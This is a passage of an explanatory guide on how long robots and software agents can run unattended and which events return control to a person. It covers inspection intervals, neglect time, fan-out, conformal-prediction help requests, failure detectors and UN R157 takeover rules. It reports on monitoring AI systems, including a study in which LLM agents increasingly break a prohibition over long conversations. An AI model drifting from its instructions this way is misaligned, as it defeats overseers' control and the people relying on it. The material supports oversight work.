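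Suppose the rubber suction cup on the parcel arm shows a hairline crack 8 hours before it tears and drops a heavy parcel onto the conveyor. Staff need 1 hour to fetch and fit a new cup, so they have 7 hours in which to find the crack. Two chances to catch it require a check every 3.5 hours:

(8 − 1)/2 = 3.5

In the worst case, a crack appears just after a check. With checks every 3.5 hours, staff can find it at 3.5 hours or at 7, and the second check still leaves exactly enough time to replace the cup before it tears. With checks every 5 hours, they would have only one chance to find it in time, because the second check would come 2 hours after the cup had torn. The unattended period for the arm therefore has to be 3.5 hours instead of 5, which adds only 39 pence an hour by the cost calculation.

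Subtracting the response time before halving matters because a supervisor who checked every 4 hours, half of the full 8, could find the crack on her second visit just as the cup tore.

A second inspection is valuable because the first may miss a crack. If each inspection misses 10 per cent of cracks, two together miss only 1 per cent, provided that they are independent. An inspector who looks twice from the same angle in the same bad light may well miss the same crack both times.

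The method also needs a reasonably consistent P-F interval. Maintenance World, another trade site, describes the interval as an average, because similar faults take different lengths of time to develop. But if cracked cups last from 4 to 12 hours, a schedule based on an 8-hour average gives too little warning of the ones that tear early. If the buyer started from 4 hours and allowed the same hour for the repair, they would need a check every 1.5 hours.

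Maintenance World adds that the mean time between failures is irrelevant to this calculation. A cup that cracks once a year needs the same warning time as one that cracks once a week. The longest useful gap between inspections depends on how quickly the fault develops. The fault rate, which was central to the cost balance, helps to decide whether inspection is worthwhile at all.

Some faults give no useful warning. If the cup tore ten minutes after the first visible crack, nobody could check the arm often enough to catch it, and the arm would need a pressure sensor that stopped it when the suction weakened. Software agents also have both kinds of fault. A manager may be able to watch a backlog grow for hours when an agent falls behind on customers' letters, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier gives no sign beforehand.

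### Measuring how long a robot can go without attention

Both calculations so far require somebody to list the faults. Olsen and Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed a method that does not. Their paper, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), measures a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. The tester chooses a measure of performance and a minimum acceptable level, then ignores the robot and times how long its performance takes to fall below that level, whatever the cause. For the parcel arm, the minimum might be 98 per cent of parcels in the right bin.

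Neglect time depends on the robot, its task and its surroundings, and it shortens as the surroundings become more difficult. A robot that can cross an empty hall alone may need help every minute in a cluttered one. Neglect time alone doesn't measure a robot's quality. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to run into trouble, so an engineer can lengthen its neglect time just by slowing it down, even if the job then takes longer.

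Progress towards a target can also be a misleading measure of performance, because a robot may be getting closer while driving into a dead end. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), found that neglect times measured in advance were consistently longer than the times people actually left their simulated robots alone. Operators redirected the robots early when they saw dead ends coming, and gave them shorter journeys because they didn't trust them with small obstacles. A supplier's figure for how long a machine can run by itself may therefore overstate how long experienced staff would leave it alone.

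Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured the decline directly in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes, and the software made them leave each robot alone for set periods of up to a minute while they guided a second robot or did arithmetic. Some students steered with a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and some gave it a series of points to visit. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with a series of points was still working at about 40 per cent of its capacity, while robots under the other two forms of control were at or near zero.

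The team then tried the last two forms of control on a real robot in a condemned building, with eight experienced users who played Tetris whenever they had to neglect it. Performance again declined less under neglect when users gave the robot a series of points, but it reached a higher level when they directed the robot junction by junction. The robot could not always determine its position accurately, so points on the map did not always match places in the building. The better choice depends on how much attention the operator can spare.

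Those neglect times are far too short to apply to the depot, but the method works on any timescale. The buyer can leave several arms alone on ordinary working days and record when each falls below 98 per cent. The average of those times is a poor choice for the unattended period, because many arms will fall below 98 per cent sooner. Crandall and colleagues suggest instead basing the threshold on 90 per cent confidence that the robot won't fail. The supervisor also has to return before the limit, since performance can keep falling while she works out what has gone wrong.

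If the depot's trial gave 6 hours, the suction cup would still limit the unattended period to 3.5 hours, because a trial in which no cup cracked would not measure the effect of a cracked one. For software agents, neglect time also differs from the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take skilled people.

### How many robots one person can look after

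Interaction time is how long a person must spend on a robot to bring it back to its best performance. Suppose an operator can leave each robot for 12 minutes and must then spend 3 minutes on it. While one robot works alone, she has time to attend to four others, so she can manage five altogether. Researchers call this number fan-out:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The formula gives an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. Olsen and Wood used a related version that divides the robot's whole active time, including any work it does while the operator is attending to it, by the interaction time. The two versions agree if the robot works throughout the interaction, as a car does while someone steers it. They differ by one if the robot stands idle, but that hardly matters for a factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup.

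To test the idea, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, others bounced off, and the most capable planned a way around. In mazes with 35 per cent obstacles, people kept an average of 1.46 simple robots, 2.94 bouncing robots or 5.11 planning robots active. With 22 per cent obstacles, the averages rose to 1.84, 3.36 and 9.09. Tripling the speed of the simple robots reduced fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot active all the time.

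Crandall and colleagues used measurements from 13 people to predict how fast others would finish a search with three robots, then tested the predictions on 24 people. The predictions were close in simple surroundings. In complex ones, some teams did much better than predicted because operators stationed robots in different areas and ignored those with no target nearby. The formula assumes that the robots are independent, which was no longer true when operators did this. The method still ranked the teams in almost the right order.

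For the parcel arms, an unattended period of 3.5 hours and a 20-minute check give a fan-out of 11.5, so one supervisor could look after 11 arms if she took no breaks and no two arms ever needed attention at once.

Real capacity is likely to be lower because robots have to wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of simulated unmanned aircraft an operator could control by up to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system, where operators dealt mainly with exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent. If similar losses applied in the depot, the supervisor could look after seven arms, or perhaps only three or four.

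Waiting also lengthens the time a robot actually goes without attention. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites an argument that one person cannot support a single vehicle while overseeing the whole fleet. Much the same may apply to people who supervise software. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers using coding agents, 58 per cent described keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding. A buyer should therefore treat fan-out as an upper limit and run a trial to find out how many systems one person can manage.

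### Consumables, drift and working hours

A system may run out of supplies or space before it reaches any of these limits. A robot with a three-hour battery needs attention after three hours unless it can recharge itself. A bin fills up, a printer uses its last label, and a software agent may spend its budget or fill its disk. To find how long each will last, the buyer divides the usable amount by the highest plausible rate of use, because a period based on the average rate would be too long on the busiest day.

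Drift sets a similar limit. If the parcel arm's aim shifts by up to 2 millimetres an hour and a parcel misses its bin once the error reaches 10 millimetres, someone must recalibrate the arm within 5 hours. A visit without recalibration leaves the error in place, so the 5 hours run from the last recalibration, even if someone has visited since.

The period also has to fit the hours when people are present. Suppose the depot has eight-hour shifts and each supervisor checks the arm 3.5 and 7 hours after starting work. The next supervisor makes her first check 3.5 hours into her shift, which is 4.5 hours after the previous check. The depot can avoid this gap by scheduling three evenly spaced checks per shift, or seven evenly spaced checks a day regardless of when shifts change.

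The higher cost of night visits doesn't justify a longer unattended period. If a night visit costs £120 because somebody has to drive in, the cost calculation gives an interval of about 14 hours, but a cracked suction cup still tears after 8. The depot has to pay for the visits, fit a sensor that detects the crack, or stop the arm when its 3.5-hour unattended period ends.

A timer outside the system should enforce that stop, particularly for software agents. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 language models and found that they often failed to account for the real time that had passed between messages. Telling an agent to "ask for a check every three hours" is therefore a poor substitute for a scheduler that suspends its permissions.

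### How rules for ships and trains set the time

Ships and trains have operated under similar limits for decades. Some of the rules set a time limit, and others set the conditions under which people may leave.

| Arrangement | Time allowed | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Periodically unattended engine room on a ship | No fixed number of hours in the international convention | The alarm calls more engineers, and machinery in immediate danger shuts down automatically |
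| Watch alarm on a ship's bridge | 3 to 12 minutes between signs of activity from the officer | A light flashes, an alarm sounds on the bridge after 15 seconds, and another calls a backup officer 15 seconds later |
| Driver vigilance device on a train, under EU rules | 5 to 60 seconds between actions by the driver | The driver gets a warning, then the train brakes |

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) allows a ship's engine room to run unattended if this is as safe as having engineers there. Typically, engineers work in the room by day and one stays on call in a cabin at night. The room needs fire detection and an alarm that reaches the engineers' quarters. The wells that collect waste liquid must be large enough to hold the normal drainage during the unattended period. The designers therefore choose the period first and size the equipment for it, but the buyer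 of an existing robot usually has to choose a period that its equipment can support.

The bridge alarm checks the person instead of the machine. An officer who falls asleep stays asleep, so regular checks can limit the harm. At 15 knots, a ship covers three nautical miles in 12 minutes, and two such ships approaching head-on close a gap of six. Twelve minutes between checks may be reasonable in open ocean but is a long time in a busy strait, so there is good reason to allow a range of intervals. The alarm calls another officer rather than stopping the ship, because a large ship takes a long time to stop and stopping can create a new danger.

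Trains need a much shorter interval, because at 160 kilometres an hour a train covers about 2.7 kilometres in a minute. A train also has a better fallback than a ship, since it can usually brake to a stop on its own track without waiting for another driver. But it can pass a red signal within seconds of the driver's last action, so separate equipment has to brake the train automatically at the signal. Vigilance devices have the same weakness as a partial valve test, because a drowsy driver may press the pedal out of habit without paying attention to the track.

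Fixed time limits are easy to inspect and leave operators little room to argue for convenient exceptions, but they can't suit every ship, route or load. If the law sets a limit for an autonomous system, the buyer should treat it as a maximum and work out whether their system needs a shorter one.

### Where a constant fault rate misleads

The cost calculation and the simplified proof-test formula both use a constant fault rate, meaning that a system is no more likely to fail in its tenth hour than in its first. This can be reasonable for some hardware. But WBDG, a guide to the design and upkeep of buildings, notes that wear, corrosion and fatigue can make reliability depend on age, and in those cases maintenance at set intervals makes sense.

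Software agents can also get worse as they run. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents kept to their instructions over long conversations. One Mistral model's compliance with a prohibition fell from 73 per cent at turn 5 to 20 per cent at turn 25, while Gemma 4 31B complied with the same prohibition every time up to turn 20. A buyer who tested the Mistral model for only five turns would greatly underestimate how often it breaks the rule later. An agent may take 25 turns in a few minutes, so its unattended period may need a limit on turns as well as hours.

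A software update can suddenly change the fault rate. Two years of good records cover only the old software, and the new version may recognise parcels better but misread a label that the old one read correctly. The depot should install the update on one arm first, return to short unattended periods, and lengthen them again only as the new version builds up its own record.

Faults shared by a whole fleet can make many machines fail at once. If ten arms each develop 0.02 independent faults an hour, the depot can expect one fault every five hours, usually on one arm at a time. But if all ten have suction cups from the same bad batch, the cups may crack on the same night, leaving the depot with ten failures to deal with together. The average fault rate over a year might still look no worse.

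Staggering the checks helps reveal such a fault sooner. If staff check one of the ten arms every 21 minutes, each arm is still checked every 3.5 hours, but someone has a chance to spot the bad batch within about 21 minutes. If they check all ten together, the first chance may not come for 3.5 hours.

Finding the cracks early may still not be enough. The calculation for a single arm allowed one hour to replace its cup, but one technician needs ten hours to replace ten cups, and the cups tear after eight. No checking schedule can fix that, so the depot needs spare technicians or a way to stop all ten arms at once.

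## Choosing the events that return control to a person

Between scheduled checks, the system itself has to alert a person when intervention is needed. It can do so only for events that somebody has named in advance and given it a way to detect. A list of events that staff write from memory will mostly cover things that have already gone wrong, so choosing the events should start with a hazard analysis.

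### From hazards to events

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is suited to choosing these events because it examines the commands that people and machines give each other as well as the parts that can break. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that many safety problems now come from unsafe interactions between components that are all working correctly. Returning control to a person at the wrong time is one such interaction.

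*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out the four steps in the method's handbook. For a robot that delivers meals along city pavements, they might go like this:

1. The analysts define what they want to prevent. One loss is an injury, and one hazard that could lead to it is a robot standing in the road when the traffic starts to move.
2. They draw the control structure. The robot's software commands the wheels, a remote operator can command the software, and cameras and a mobile network carry information back.
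3. They look for unsafe commands. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it does harm, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about. The network might fail, for instance, or the operator might be busy with another robot.

Adding an event that returns control to a person can add a hazard, because the command "call the operator" can go wrong in four ways. The robot may fail to call when a van blocks the ramp on the far side of the road. It may call halfway across and stand in traffic waiting for an answer. It may call so late that the lights change before the operator understands the scene. Or the operator may end the session before the robot is back on the pavement.

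A scenario becomes a hand-back event if the robot can detect the problem and a person could do something useful in the time available. If harm would occur before a person could act, the robot needs an automatic response. If the robot can't detect the problem, staff have to look for it at a scheduled check. Engineers should be able to test the resulting requirement. For example, they can test "the robot must confirm that the far ramp is clear before it leaves the kerb", but not "the robot must take care at crossings".

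STPA takes time because it produces many scenarios, which *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) attributes to the different types of cause that the method distinguishes. It can also miss an unsafe command if nobody thinks of it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists STPA alongside fault trees, which work back from an accident to its causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from each part that might fail. Operating experience also helps identify events. *Sidewalk Delivery Robot Operations*, an online checklist, includes vandalism and customers who don't turn up, which an analysis that starts from injuries could easily leave out.

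### Seven classes of event

The events fall into seven classes. The table gives an invented example of each, with figures that a real buyer would have to justify.

| Class | Trigger | Detection | Threshold | Warning time | Receiver | What the system does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned limit | A parcel arm is running out of labels | Label counter | 200 left | 20 minutes at the busiest rate | Shift supervisor | Keeps sorting until the last label |
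| Unplanned change in the surroundings | A trolley blocks a hospital robot's corridor | Cameras and route planner | No clear route for 2 minutes | None, but the robot is already standing still | Porter | Waits beside the wall |
| Internal fault | A parcel arm's suction cup leaks | Pressure sensor | Suction 20 per cent below normal | A few seconds | Technician | Puts the parcel down and stops |
| Low confidence | A software agent can't tell a complaint from a cancellation | Scores for each possible answer | More than one plausible answer | Until the reply is due | Clerk | Sets the letter aside and continues with others |
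| Action that needs permission | A software agent prepares a large payment | Rule in the payment system | £500 | Until the payment is due | Named approver | Holds the payment |
| A person's own request | A worker wants a warehouse robot to stop | Pause button | One press | None | The worker | Stops and stays stopped |
| Absence of the receiver | Nobody can reach the technician on call | Her phone checks in every 5 minutes | Two missed check-ins | Unknown, since a fault could come at any time | Backup technician | Finishes its trip and parks |

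UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their own lane, also separates planned events from unplanned ones. The distinction matters because a system can warn people of a planned event, but the warning is useful only if it comes early. If a robot arm could call for more labels twenty minutes before they run out but waits until the last one is gone, work stops.

The detector for an internal fault should not depend on the part that fails. A crashed controller can't report its own crash, so a separate timer has to raise the alarm when the controller's regular signal stops. Control can also return at a person's request. Anyone near a machine should be able to stop it, but only trained staff should be able to steer or restart it.

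The receiver's absence needs its own row because every other row relies on somebody answering. If the system doesn't detect that the technician has left until it calls her, it has already used up some of the warning time.

The receiver can be a passer-by rather than an employee. Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help* (2026) describes a prototype delivery robot that asks a pedestrian to press the button at a crossing. The scene comes from a promotional video. Passers-by have no duty to help, so a robot that relies on them still needs a member of staff as backup.

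Written rules can trigger most of these events. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a research review, found that rules for when to intervene are easy to inspect but prone to fail when conditions change. Learned policies can adapt to individual people, but it is harder to establish what they may do and when. A buyer should probably use fixed rules for permissions and stop buttons, where predictability matters most, and use learned methods only to judge when low confidence should return control to a person.

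### Three events for a delivery robot

Serve Robotics, an American company, says its delivery robots navigate mostly on their own while trained remote operators monitor the fleet and step in when needed. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* lists blocked ramps, construction detours and bad network zones among the places where robots might need help, and says no public figure shows how often Serve's robots need it. The figures below are therefore invented, and assume a robot that travels at 1.5 metres a second.

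| Event | Detection | Threshold | Warning time | Receiver | What the robot does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned limit: the battery runs low | Charge meter and distance to the depot | 1.5 times the charge needed to get home | 11 minutes of spare charge from 2 km away | Dispatcher, who arranges another delivery | Turns for home |
| Change in the surroundings: a van blocks the far ramp | Cameras | Ramp not clear for 60 seconds | No fixed limit while the robot is on the pavement | Remote operator, who can approve another crossing | Waits without blocking the near ramp |
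| Absence of the receiver: the operator's connection fails | A signal every second | Three missed signals | None | Field worker, whom the control room sends after 10 minutes | Finishes any crossing it has begun, then waits on the pavement |

The battery threshold depends on distance because a fixed one, such as 20 per cent, would send the robot home too early when it was near the depot and perhaps too late when it was far away. The trip home from 2 kilometres takes about 22 minutes, so reserving 50 per cent more charge than the trip needs leaves about 11 minutes to spare.

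The robot takes 8 seconds to cross a road 12 metres wide. If the connection fails just after the robot leaves the kerb, it takes 3 seconds to detect the loss, and nobody can help during the remaining 5. The robot should therefore start only crossings that it can finish without help, and check the ramp and the connection first.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

Low confidence is the hardest class of event to specify because no instrument comparable to a battery meter can measure whether a learned model has understood an instruction.

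Many models give each possible answer a score, and the scores add up to 1. Calling a person whenever the highest score falls below, say, 0.8 works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the probability of being right. About 80 per cent of answers with a calibrated score of 0.8 are right. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, warn that neural networks can be overconfident, and that their estimates of uncertainty often get worse in surroundings that differ from their training. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, report an extreme case in which a small language model, before they trained it for their tasks, gave high scores to wrong actions throughout their tests.

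An engineer can rescale a model's scores to match results on past decisions, but this won't help if the model gives right and wrong answers much the same scores. *SAFE* (2025) tested failure detectors on robots whose models turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. It measured how often each detector ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. On unfamiliar tasks with the model OpenVLA, a detector that used the model's highest probabilities scored 54 per cent, while one trained on the model's internal activity during past successes and failures scored 73 per cent.

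Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs. The detector compares what the model is processing now with stored examples and raises an alarm when the difference is large. It doesn't need examples of failure, which are scarce for a new machine. But a general-purpose robot constantly meets new tasks and does many of them well. In one of the simulated tests in *SAFE*, a detector of this kind scored 88 per cent on known tasks and 53 per cent on new ones. The detector trained on both successes and failures fell only from 90 to 85 per cent.

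Even that detector can become unreliable when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested it on real robot arms with new objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On one arm set-up, the *SAFE* detector scored 0.41, while an alarm that went off on every run would have scored 0.73. Adding altered scenes and instructions to the detector's training and calibration helped, but no version scored above 0.58. A constant alarm does well on this measure when more than half of the runs fail, as they did here, so the comparison doesn't prove the detector useless. Still, a buyer who moves a robot to a new site should test its detector again there.

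### How conformal prediction decides when to ask

Conformal prediction turns unreliable scores into a rule with a statistical guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

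1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not on the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program reads its score for each letter.
3. The robot keeps every option that scores at least as high as a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

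The researchers set the cut-off using situations for which they already know the right answer. For each one, they calculate 1 minus the model's score for that answer, so a high value means the model did badly. Let *N* be the number of situations and *ε* the failure rate they will accept. They sort the values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. If that value is *q*, the cut-off is 1 − *q*.

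With 400 situations and an acceptable failure rate of 15 per cent, the position is 401 × 0.85, or 341 after rounding up. If the 341st value is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.3. A robot that scored the plastic bowl at 0.5 and the metal bowl at 0.35 would keep both options and ask which one the person meant.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranking. If a new situation comes from the same source as the other 400, its value is equally likely to hold any of the 401 ranks. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st value is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85 per cent. Whenever that happens, the right answer is among the options the robot keeps. An unlucky set of 400 could still produce a poor cut-off, so Ren and colleagues made theirs slightly stricter to reach 99 per cent confidence in the result.

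The argument holds even if the scores are uncalibrated, but poor scores leave more options above the cut-off, so the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, the planner needed help in 67 per cent of cases with the language model PaLM-2L and 86 per cent with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters.

A plan with several steps needs another adjustment because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues scored each sequence by the lowest score the right answer received at any step, so a cut-off based on those scores covers the entire plan.

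They tried this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. They set a target of 75 per cent, and in 50 trials the arm completed 74 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58 per cent of the steps and in 92 per cent of the trials, so nobody could have left it alone for long.

### Later versions and where the guarantee fails

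Wang and colleagues trained a language model to leave fewer wrong options above the cut-off, so that it would ask for help less often. They tested it in a simulated grid world with six possible actions. With a target of 95 per cent, the model asked for help at 9.7 per cent of steps, compared with 12.7 per cent after ordinary training. With a target of 85 per cent, the rates were 1.0 and 3.7 per cent. Changing the target made a bigger difference than changing the training. Raising it from 85 to 96 per cent increased the new model's requests from 1.0 to 13.3 per cent of steps.

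KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. In the kitchen, 87 per cent of the plans were right, which met the 85 per cent target, but the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this by having the robot predict the results of ten possible movements before choosing one. If several results could fit the instruction, the robot asks what the person meant. If none fits, it asks the person to take the controls.

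In a cup-moving task, people intervened in 6 per cent of the robot's steps, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 per cent when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its model disagreed. In a harder task with a block and a hole, the rates were 5, 6 and 26 per cent, in the same order. The team counted each question as one step, however long the person took to answer, which favours a robot that asks questions. Their guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of the predicted results.

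Feliren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to simulated robots that follow directions through buildings. On one standard set of routes, they aimed to have the right action among the listed options 90 per cent of the time. When they treated every step as a separate example, although the steps of one route depend on each other, they achieved only 85 to 89 per cent. When they instead used the worst step of each route, much as KnowNo does for plans, the figure rose to between 94 and 99 per cent, but the lists of options were longer, which gave the robots more reasons to ask for help.

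New surroundings remain a problem for all these methods, because the ranking argument requires the new situation to come from the same source as the old ones. Feliren and colleagues' method, which is meant to cover every step of a route, did so at almost exactly the target rate when they mixed the routes at random. When they calibrated it in familiar buildings and tested it in new ones, it fell short in all but one of their comparisons. Wang and colleagues' planner did better, reaching 98 per cent in a different grid world against a target of 95, but nothing guaranteed that result.

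The guarantee also assumes that the person gives the right answer. Feliren and colleagues used a simulated helper that knew the whole map and never made a mistake, which a tired operator can't match. The promised rate is also an average, so a delivery robot could meet a 95 per cent target while failing at every level crossing, if crossings made up less than 5 per cent of its work and it succeeded everywhere else. Where a rare situation is dangerous, the buyer should calibrate for it separately or name it as an event that returns control to a person.

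Finally, a buyer has to ask which kind of error a guarantee limits. KnowNo limits how often the robot acts wrongly but not how many questions it asks. *SAFE* sets its threshold from successful runs so that no more than a chosen share of them trigger a false alarm, but it does not limit how many failures it misses. *FailureSpot* (2026), a later detector, sets its threshold the same way. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise "95 per cent confidence" for a detector that misses half of all failures.

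### Choosing between missed and needless hand-backs

A lower threshold for returning control to a person means fewer missed hand-backs but more needless ones. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 need a person. A sensitive detector catches 90 per cent of those 10 but raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the other 9,990. A stricter detector catches 80 per cent and raises false alarms on 0.1 per cent.

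| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that need a person | 9 | 8 |
| Needless calls | 100 | 10 |
| Total calls | 109 | 18 |
| Missed hand-backs | 1 | 2 |

So few decisions need a person that even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces eleven needless calls for every useful one.

The sensitive detector prevents one more miss a day but makes 90 more needless calls to staff. If each call takes two minutes and staff cost £20 an hour, the extra calls cost £60 a day. That is worth spending if a miss could put a robot in front of a bus, but not if a miss only sends a parcel to the wrong shelf and it comes back the next morning.

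This comparison assumes that people answer the hundredth call as carefully as the first. Over an eight-hour shift, the sensitive detector calls every four and a half minutes, and somebody who dismissed every call without looking would be right 92 per cent of the time. Bainbridge's warning that operators stop trusting equipment that fails too often probably applies to alarms too. If people handle 95 per cent of the real calls correctly with the strict detector but only 80 per cent with the sensitive one, they prevent 7.6 and 7.2 errors a day respectively. The strict detector is then better even ignoring the burden of answering calls. With these numbers, it prevents more errors whenever the sensitive detector's extra calls reduce people's accuracy by more than a ninth.

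For most work, the strict detector is the better starting point, as long as the system can reverse its mistakes or a scheduled check will find them. The sensitive detector is better where errors would be severe or permanent, but the buyer has to limit the needless calls that reach people, for example by adding a slower automatic check before a person is called. If that check removed nine in ten of the needless calls and none of the real ones, the sensitive detector would make about 19 calls a day and still miss only 1. The same system can also use different thresholds for different decisions. A delivery robot might call a person if it has the slightest doubt before entering a road, but hardly ever about which side of the pavement to use.

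The benefit of asking for help diminishes as a system asks more often. In Feliren and colleagues' simulation, one navigation model reached its destination 71.2 per cent of the time without help. Asking at a rate of 6.4 per cent raised its success rate to 76.9 per cent, and asking at a rate of 32.3 per cent raised it to 91.1 per cent. More than doubling the asking rate again, to 68.7 per cent, added less than 8 percentage points.

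Daily averages can also obscure short surges in calls for help. Jaimin (2026), in *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot*, a blog post about delivery robots, points out that a rainstorm that confuses one robot's cameras confuses every robot in the city at once. Staff can easily answer eighteen calls spread over a day, but eighteen in ten minutes could leave most of the robots waiting. The threshold therefore needs testing in bad weather, with the number of staff who would actually be on duty.

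### Events that the system cannot detect

In March 2026, two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago within two days of each other. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Serve, which ran one of the robots, said three of the robot's sensors had failed at the same moment and the glass was hard to see in its video. Normally, when one sensor fails, the others make up for it. But if all of them show an open pavement, returning control to a person when the robot's confidence falls below a threshold will not help, because its confidence will stay high.

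The other robot belonged to Coco Robotics, and a remote operator was already involved. Dull light made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and the operator decided to steer around a post and through the shelter. An operator who relies on the robot's cameras can miss the same things the robot does, so returning control to a person protects only if that person has better information or better judgement.

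Serve responded by making its robots slow down near bus shelters. The slowdown relies on a map, so it works even if a robot doesn't detect the shelter, but it fails when the city puts up a new shelter that isn't on the map. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania are also working on an ultrasonic sensor, since sound does not pass through glass.

Until every robot has such a sensor, someone has to check in person. A technician can hold a clean sheet of glass in front of a robot to see whether it stops, and can walk each route to look for new shelters. Cleaning the robot's cameras is not enough, because dirt on a shelter makes the glass easier to see, and the next heavy rain may wash that dirt off.

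A check of this kind has to use information that doesn't come from the system itself. The parcel arm's log will show every parcel in the right bin even if some were misplaced, because the arm records the intended bin, so a supervisor has to open some of the bins. Likewise, if a software agent has read 3 April as 4 March, all the dates in its report will agree, and only someone who compares a few of them with the original letters will find the mistake.

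## Handing control to a driver in time

Detecting a hand-back event helps only if somebody can take control in time. This is hardest in a level 3 car, which drives itself but relies on a driver as backup. The driver may be reading a magazine when the car issues a transition demand, a request to take over. At 130 km/h, the car travels 36 metres every second before she takes control. Its makers have to allow for the time real drivers take to respond, and for drivers who don't respond at all.

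### Five steps between the warning and control

Suppose cones close the lane ahead and the car calls its driver. She then has to do five things:

1. She notices the warning, which she may at first mistake for a message on her phone.
2. She looks up from the magazine and at the road.
3. She works out what is happening. Her lane is ending, and there is a lorry beside her.
4. She decides to slow down and move in behind the lorry, because she has no room to pass it.
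5. She puts the magazine down, takes the wheel and brakes.

The steps can overlap, and a driver may have her hands on the wheel before she understands the scene. If she grips it after 2 seconds but doesn't see the lorry until 6, a timer that stops when she grips the wheel will record a fast take-over, even though she isn't ready to steer during the next 4 seconds, in which the car travels 144 metres.

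Engineers who work on other AI systems face the same problem. ISO/IEC TS 8200, the technical specification on controllability, covers the process and cost of transferring control and how to react to uncertainty during the transfer, according to ISO (2024). A transfer should be easy to carry out within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and should interrupt both sides as little as possible, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024* (2024).

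Handing control to a driver takes away her reading time, but the main drawback is the added risk while neither she nor the car is fully in charge. According to the AI Standards Hub's entry, both sides can be uncertain. For example, the driver and the car may each be unable to tell whether the other has detected a lorry. TS 8200 is a general framework, so the number of seconds allowed for the handover has to come from the rules for cars.

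### When the car has to call its driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets those figures for automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, in force from January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h.

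Four supplements have followed. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes them in *UN R157* (2022). The summaries mention lane changes, data recording and electromagnetic interference, but no change to the time a driver gets to take over. In September 2026 a UN working party supported a further supplement on the maker's safety management.

The regulation requires manufacturers to declare in advance the types of situation in which the car will demand that the driver take over. It also specifies when the car must issue that demand.

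| Event | Example | When the transition demand must start |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The motorway exit on the driver's route | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if she doesn't respond |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings | As soon as the car detects it |
| Fault that stops the system meeting the regulation | A failed sensor | Immediately on detection |
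| Driver out of position | She leaves her seat for more than one second, or unbuckles her belt | When the car detects it |
| Driver unavailable | Her eyes have closed | After no more than 15 seconds of a separate warning |
| Driver uses the controls | She presses a pedal or switches on the indicator | When the input is strong enough to be deliberate |

Under the rule for planned events, the car must plan for the driver not responding. If it can't drive itself past an exit, it must ask her to take over early enough that it can wait for a response and still stop before the exit if none comes.

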